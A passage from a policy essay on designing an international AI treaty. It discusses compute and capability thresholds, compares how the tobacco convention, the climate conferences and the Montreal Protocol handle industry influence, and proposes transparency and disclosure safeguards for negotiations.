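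Cloud companies could provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that virtually all of the computing capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. Those partners know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but they may not know how much of that time went into one model rather than failed experiments or serving customers. They also have their own interests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and several of them train large models themselves. Governments could require reports from data centres, but they would still need a developer's records to work out how much computing a single model used.

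The word "trained" could also create an exemption. Developers now often train a model in stages, first on a large body of text and later through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. If the treaty counted only the first stage, a developer could shift more training to the second and stay below the threshold. It might likewise use a large internal model to produce training data for a smaller one that it sells. Most ministers would regard the definition of training as a technical matter, but it could exempt a powerful model even if the threshold stayed the same.

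### When capability replaces computation

A capability test avoids some of these problems, because models trained with more computation are not always more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than models with smaller training runs, such as GPT-5. A rule based on computation would burden xAI for training inefficiently and could miss a competitor that achieved the same result with less. Replacing it with a capability test would help xAI and hurt the more efficient developer.

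Choosing a pass mark is difficult, though, because a difference of a few points could decide whether a company had any duties at all. Epoch AI, which publishes scores for record-setting models, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 162.5. Both would pass at 160, but the uncertainty range for each extends below that mark. At 155, five models that set records up to June 2026 would pass, all from these two companies, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro would miss by two points. These counts exclude models that never set a record but could also pass.

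States would probably choose a test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, rather than a general index that combines results from many benchmarks. Developers have some of the best specialists in writing such tests and the most experience of running them. They could make a test more accurate by pointing out that a model already knows the published answers, or they could make it easier for a model to stay below the threshold by limiting the tools and time it gets. Independent testers could repeat the test on a released model, but for an internal model they would need access from the developer, which could also decide which version they see.

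## Which safeguards limit industry influence, and what do they cost?

Rules of procedure can't remove the knowledge advantage AI developers would have over most delegates, but they can limit how developers use it. Treaty bodies have tried three models. The tobacco convention excludes companies from its meetings. UN climate conferences admit companies and ask participants to disclose whom they work for. The Montreal Protocol takes advice from panels that include company engineers but leaves the drafting and decisions to states.

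### What the tobacco treaty requires

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control legally requires parties to protect their health policies on tobacco from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", a phrase broad enough to include a government's own tobacco company. The duty applies to "setting and implementing" these policies, so it covers enforcement as well as the writing of laws. But parties need to act only "in accordance with national law", so a state whose constitution protects lobbying does not have to ban it. The article also leaves each government to decide what protection involves.

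In November 2008 the parties unanimously adopted guidelines that supply the missing detail. WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* begins with the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". The main recommendations follow from it:

- Contact (2.1 and 2.2): governments should deal with tobacco companies only when they strictly need to in order to regulate them, and in public where possible, for example at hearings.
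- Voluntary programmes and drafts (3.1 to 3.4): governments should reject any voluntary code that companies offer in place of a law, as they did with Project Cerberus, and any policy that the industry helped to write.
- Conflicts of interest (4.1 to 4.8): officials should declare and sell their direct interests in the industry. Its employees should not sit on any public body that sets tobacco policy.
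- Information (5.2 to 5.4): companies should regularly report their production, market share, marketing costs and lobbying, and should face penalties for false information.
- Publicity and benefits (6.1 to 7.3): governments should not endorse the industry's charitable work or give it tax breaks.

Under recommendation 4.9, governments should not put anyone who works for the tobacco industry, or for "any entity working to further its interests", on a national delegation to treaty meetings. Recommendation 8.3 extends this to representatives of state-owned tobacco companies.

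All of these recommendations use "should", and the guidelines only encourage parties to follow them as far as national law allows. A government that brought a tobacco executive to a meeting would be ignoring the guidelines, but proving that it had broken the treaty would be harder. In 2018 the parties tried to make such cases easier to spot. WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers*, a draft decision for that year's conference, contained declaration-of-interest forms for governments, international organisations and campaign groups. According to the campaign group Corporate Accountability (2021), the adopted version encourages each government to choose its own format. A government that wants to hide a delegate's connections can therefore design a form that omits them.

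### How well have governments complied?

Fooks and colleagues (2017) found that governments had carried out the guidelines selectively. Their rules typically applied only to health ministries, leaving out the economic and trade ministries, where tobacco companies have looked for allies. The rules also typically did not explicitly cover third parties acting for the industry, and governments systematically overlooked the recommendations that would help them monitor companies.

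Another gap is that Recommendation 4.9 is aimed at people who work for the tobacco industry and does not clearly cover officials who sympathise with it. Cruz (2025), in *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference*, reports criticism of two agriculture officials in the Philippine delegation to the treaty's November 2025 conference. Both had held senior posts at the National Tobacco Administration, a government agency. The word "dominate" in the headline goes further than the list of delegates supports, since nine of the 23 came from the health department. A Philippine law conflicts more directly with the guidelines, because it gives the tobacco industry a seat on the committee that regulates its products.

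At the Geneva conference, a proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed. The parties also postponed a decision on e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products to 2027, after failing to reach consensus on rival texts from Brazil and from Saint Kitts and Nevis. In Sassmannshausen (2025), *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies blamed the industry and called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control". *Structuring decisions, unprecedented pressures and prospects for the global fight against tobacco* (2025), by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, argues instead that governments contained the pressure, and the official list of decisions from WHO FCTC (2025) includes one on new tobacco control measures.

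Neither account shows that a company changed a decision. Smoke Free Sweden, a campaign that opposes strict rules on new nicotine products, reprinted a proposal by Saint Kitts and Nevis for a working group on "harm reduction" in a 2025 report. Four of the report's authors have had financial links to the tobacco industry. But Saint Kitts and Nevis had made the proposal at the previous conference, in 2024, so the reprint shows only that the campaign liked it. Companies may have suggested the idea to the government earlier, but there is no public evidence that settles whether they did.

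Exclusion also has drawbacks. It keeps out tobacco growers as well as cigarette manufacturers, and an Indian farmers' federation complained that its members were "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". The federation has long opposed tobacco control, but farmers would bear some of the cost of a strict treaty whoever represents them. Industry representatives also accuse the treaty body of working in secret, according to Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions*. This complaint is more persuasive when the conference closes sessions to other observers and the press, as it did in Geneva according to the *COP11 Daily Bulletin 20th November* from ITGA, the tobacco growers' association.

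### Lobbying in capitals

A company that cannot enter the conference can lobby a government before its delegates leave home. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that before the 2025 conference, the Honduran foreign ministry invited British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and a Philip Morris subsidiary to a meeting about the country's position, and asked the private sector for contributions. This was probably more useful to the companies than observer status, because Honduras had not yet settled its position. Outsiders could find out about the meeting because the government described it on its website, but few governments publish so much.

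Brazilian tobacco organisations travelled to Geneva, failed to get into the sessions, and met Brazil's ambassador there several times. Yet Brazil proposed the stricter of the two texts on new nicotine products. This is only a partial test of the growers' influence, because they cared more about rules on farming and filters, but it shows that good access to a government may not change its position.

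Corporate Accountability alleges that during an earlier meeting of the conference, Philip Morris International staff worked from a hotel an hour away and secretly met delegates there.

It is unclear how much of this lobbying results from exclusion, since tobacco companies were already concentrating on sympathetic governments years before the guidelines existed. Still, exclusion removes the most visible lobbying, because conferences publish lists of participants and most ministries do not publish comparable lists of their visitors.

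### Disclosure at the climate conferences

The UN climate convention has no equivalent of Article 5.3. Instead, its secretariat has gradually asked participants for more information. From 2023 they had to state their affiliation, and could choose to explain their relationship with the body that nominated them, according to CTV News' *UN requires delegates at climate talks to reveal affiliation*. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* describes three additions for the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil:

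- Participants choose the type of organisation they belong to from a menu.
- They may name whoever directly paid for them to attend.
- They may declare that their participation is consistent with the aims of the climate treaties.

According to the secretariat's page, participants can choose whether to reveal their funding under the new rules, although The Independent reported that they had to. If they decline to answer, the published list shows that they declined. The larger weakness is that the rules cover observers and people attending for related climate projects, but not national delegations.

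At UN climate talks, many industry representatives arrive with national delegations. Governments can give out ordinary "Party" badges and "overflow" badges for extra people. *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust*, by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, examined a campaign coalition's count of 1,773 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2024 conference in Baku. Nearly 70% of them had one of these two badges, and 339 were officially state negotiators. About 15% of all attendees had not disclosed an affiliation, and over 90% of those people had national badges, which give the best access.

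Headline counts of lobbyists need careful reading. The number of fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30 in Belém fell by about 10%, from 1,773 to 1,602, while their share of a smaller conference rose. Hindustan Times' *Over 1,600 fossil fuel lobbyists attend COP30 in Brazil* instead reports a 12% increase.

For the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, the same coalition counted something else. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covers 103 companies and associations with especially poor records on climate lobbying, so its total cannot show whether industry attendance rose or fell. It is more useful on how their people got in:

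| Route into the Antalya conference | People from the 103 groups | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow badges from governments | 222 | 44% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 203 | 41% |
| Guests of the host country | 45 | 9% |
| Official national delegations | 31 | 6% |

The optional question about funding plainly applies to the 203 people who came through non-governmental organisations, but it does not apply to the 253 who came through governments. The groups included three technology companies, and Amazon, which also trains AI models, had 12 people there.

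Disclosure by national delegates may have improved slightly between COP30 in Belém and COP31 in Antalya. In Belém, 54% gave no type of affiliation or chose a vague one such as "Guest" or "Other", according to Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30*. In Antalya, 19% refused to explain their relationship with the delegation, or 42% including those who called themselves guests, according to the same group's *COP31* (Gulati, 2026). The 42% figure is the fairer one to compare with Belém's 54%, but the comparison is still rough because the categories differ.

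The European Commission has gone beyond disclosure by screening its own delegation for fossil fuel interests at the last two conferences before Antalya. But Transparency International's *COP Talks* found that nine EU member states still accredited 63 people with such links in Belém. Most worked for utilities, banks and infrastructure firms, so a rule covering only oil companies would have missed them.

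An oil company representative told Down To Earth (*COP31*, 2026) that the industry attends to help develop practical alternatives. The disclosure rules don't make it possible to check this, because they reveal who attended but not what anyone asked for. They do provide most of the data for the counts above, so journalists and campaigners know whom to question.

### Taking evidence from companies while states decide

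Managed participation tries to keep companies' knowledge and limit their control over the text. For an AI treaty it could work in five steps:

1. States write specific questions, such as how quickly a developer can shut down a model that millions of people are using.
2. Developers, independent testers and academics answer in writing, and the secretariat publishes the answers.
3. A technical panel compares them, questions the contributors in public, and writes a report that records any disagreement.
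4. The panel presents its report to all delegations and answers their questions.
5. The panel leaves, and states draft and vote without it.

The first session of the tobacco negotiations opened in a similar way, with a public hearing for health groups, tobacco companies and growers. ITGA describes it as the only time the sector was meaningfully heard. The companies' evidence did not stop states from adopting a strong treaty. The guidelines still recommend public hearings when governments need to talk to the industry, so even the exclusion model allows companies to give evidence.

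The New Indian Express' *Big Oil lobbyists outnumber climate vulnerable nations at Brazil summit* suggests that, under the Montreal Protocol, chemical makers faced limits like those on tobacco companies. This is misleading, because company engineers sat on the protocol's technical panels. Those panels struggled with partly political questions, and an AI panel would too. It could estimate how often a test misses a dangerous ability, but governments would have to decide how many misses to accept.

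Managed participation is also the most expensive of the three models to run because it needs experts, staff and time. States may lose interest in a report that arrives after they have made their bargains. The people who write the questions also have considerable influence over the answers.

### Should an AI treaty copy the tobacco model?

The argument for excluding AI developers has four premises:

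1. Developers' commercial interests conflict with the purpose of the treaty.
2. Companies use access to negotiators to weaken the text.
3. Disclosure and managed participation cannot prevent this.
4. Negotiators can learn what they need without company staff in the room.

If all four are true, a treaty body should keep developers and the groups they fund out of its meetings and its delegations.

Developers have a conflict of interest, since limits on training or release could cost them a great deal of money. Their conflict differs from the one in the tobacco guidelines, which rest on the fact that cigarettes are addictive and kill people who use them as intended. Unlike a treaty against smoking, which succeeds when the industry sells less, an AI treaty could succeed while developers sell more, if the models were safer. AI also has beneficial uses in medicine, science and education, and a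 rule written without knowledge of them could do real harm.

AI's beneficial uses do not settle who should write the treaty. Medicines are useful too, but few people would let a drug company decide whether its own product is safe. The benefits are a reason to consult hospitals, teachers and other users, who have less to lose from strict duties on developers.

The historical evidence that industry access weakens treaties is mixed. Excluding the chemical industry entirely would have deprived the Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators of useful advice on inspections. But the companies gave that advice without sitting on the drafting committee, so the case supports managed participation better than open access.

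The climate conferences show that partial disclosure does little to restrict companies. Nobody has tried complete disclosure there, so the conferences are not evidence that it would fail. Managed participation has worked on some technical questions, so safeguards short of exclusion can probably help.

The last premise is the most difficult, because developers hold knowledge that regulators need. Supporters of exclusion have three replies:

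- Independent evaluators can test models themselves, if the law gives them access to internal ones. They also need money from someone other than the developer, or at least a developer that cannot choose or dismiss them.
- Governments can build public research capacity, as the European Commission has begun to do. Few other governments could afford the staff and computing power, so a treaty would need to share the results.
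- Governments can compel disclosure. The tobacco guidelines do not give up the industry's information. They recommend that governments demand it, with penalties for lying and protection for trade secrets. A similar duty could cover the computation used to train a model.

These replies answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Officials who rely on a form get answers only to the questions they thought to ask, without an engineer who ran the tests to warn them if they asked the wrong ones. Until a treaty is in force, states can compel information only from companies under their own jurisdiction, so most delegations would depend on the United States, China or the EU to pass it on.

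Full exclusion would also be hard to define. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should avoid partnerships with the industry, and those that don't own a tobacco company should not invest in one. Many governments already use AI developers' products, and Canada has invested in one developer, Cohere. A ban on everyone who furthers the industry's interests might exclude university researchers with a small grant from a developer.

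The full tobacco model is therefore a poor fit for AI, but three of its rules do not depend on an irreconcilable conflict between an industry and the public interest. They bar company employees from national delegations, prevent voluntary codes from replacing law, and require companies to provide information when a government demands it. An AI treaty could adopt these rules and take other evidence through a panel.

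### Five choices for an AI treaty

| Choice | Harm it prevents | Cost | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish each draft | A clause disappears and nobody outside can tell when | Governments speak less frankly and find it harder to back down | Delegates bargain over unofficial papers and publish only the result |
| Declare employers and funders | A lobbyist poses as an official or an independent expert | Administration, less privacy, and the loss of some experts | A developer pays through a law firm or think tank |
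| Separate the technical panel from the drafting group | People with a commercial interest write the definitions | Slower talks, and drafters who may misunderstand the advice | A government appoints a panel member as its adviser |
| Pay for poorer delegations' experts | Small delegations rely on wording from companies | Money, and influence for whoever donates it | Developers offer free training outside the fund |
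| State that voluntary membership is not proof of compliance | A weak programme takes the place of a legal duty | Less reason for companies to join good programmes | A state copies the weak programme into its own law |

Drafts are most useful to outsiders if the secretariat publishes them between sessions, with brackets around disputed text, and names the state that proposed each change. The meetings could stay closed so that delegates could still explore a compromise in private. Publication would reduce the kind of advantage that companies with government contacts had over campaigners in the Council of Europe talks. It would also let outsiders compare drafts, which is necessary to support any serious claim about influence.

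Declarations should be compulsory for everyone with a badge, including government delegates, whom the optional questions in Belém left out. A useful form would ask for all employers and clients from the past three years, including current ones, and for the original source of any funding, so that a think tank could not list itself as the source. The secretariat would refuse a badge to anyone who left the form blank and would check a sample of the answers. Small past payments might need only a declaration, to avoid losing good researchers.

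Conference badge forms don't cover meetings held in national capitals, so each delegation could also publish a list of its government's meetings with developers about the treaty, starting on the day the mandate is agreed, along with the written requests it received. This would be unpopular because ministries would have to keep records across several departments, and officials could still avoid disclosure by taking a phone call. But without it, stricter rules at the conference would mostly benefit companies with a sympathetic home state.

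The technical panel needs a rule that bars its members from serving on a national delegation during the same negotiation. Its members could include developers' staff if they are a minority and come from competing companies. States should also decide in advance which questions are political, such as how much risk to accept, and keep those questions away from the panel.

Funding for poorer delegations might be the most cost-effective of the five safeguards. To illustrate with invented figures, sending two specialists from each of 40 delegations to four sessions, at $5,000 per person per session, would cost $1.6 million. The money should come from states' regular contributions or a compulsory levy on developers, because a company that donates voluntarily can threaten to stop.

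The clause on voluntary programmes could read, "Membership of a voluntary programme shall not by itself prove compliance with this treaty." The words "by itself" allow for approved codes like the EU's. A government asked about its developers could not simply list those that had signed up. It would also need to show that somebody had checked what the companies did.
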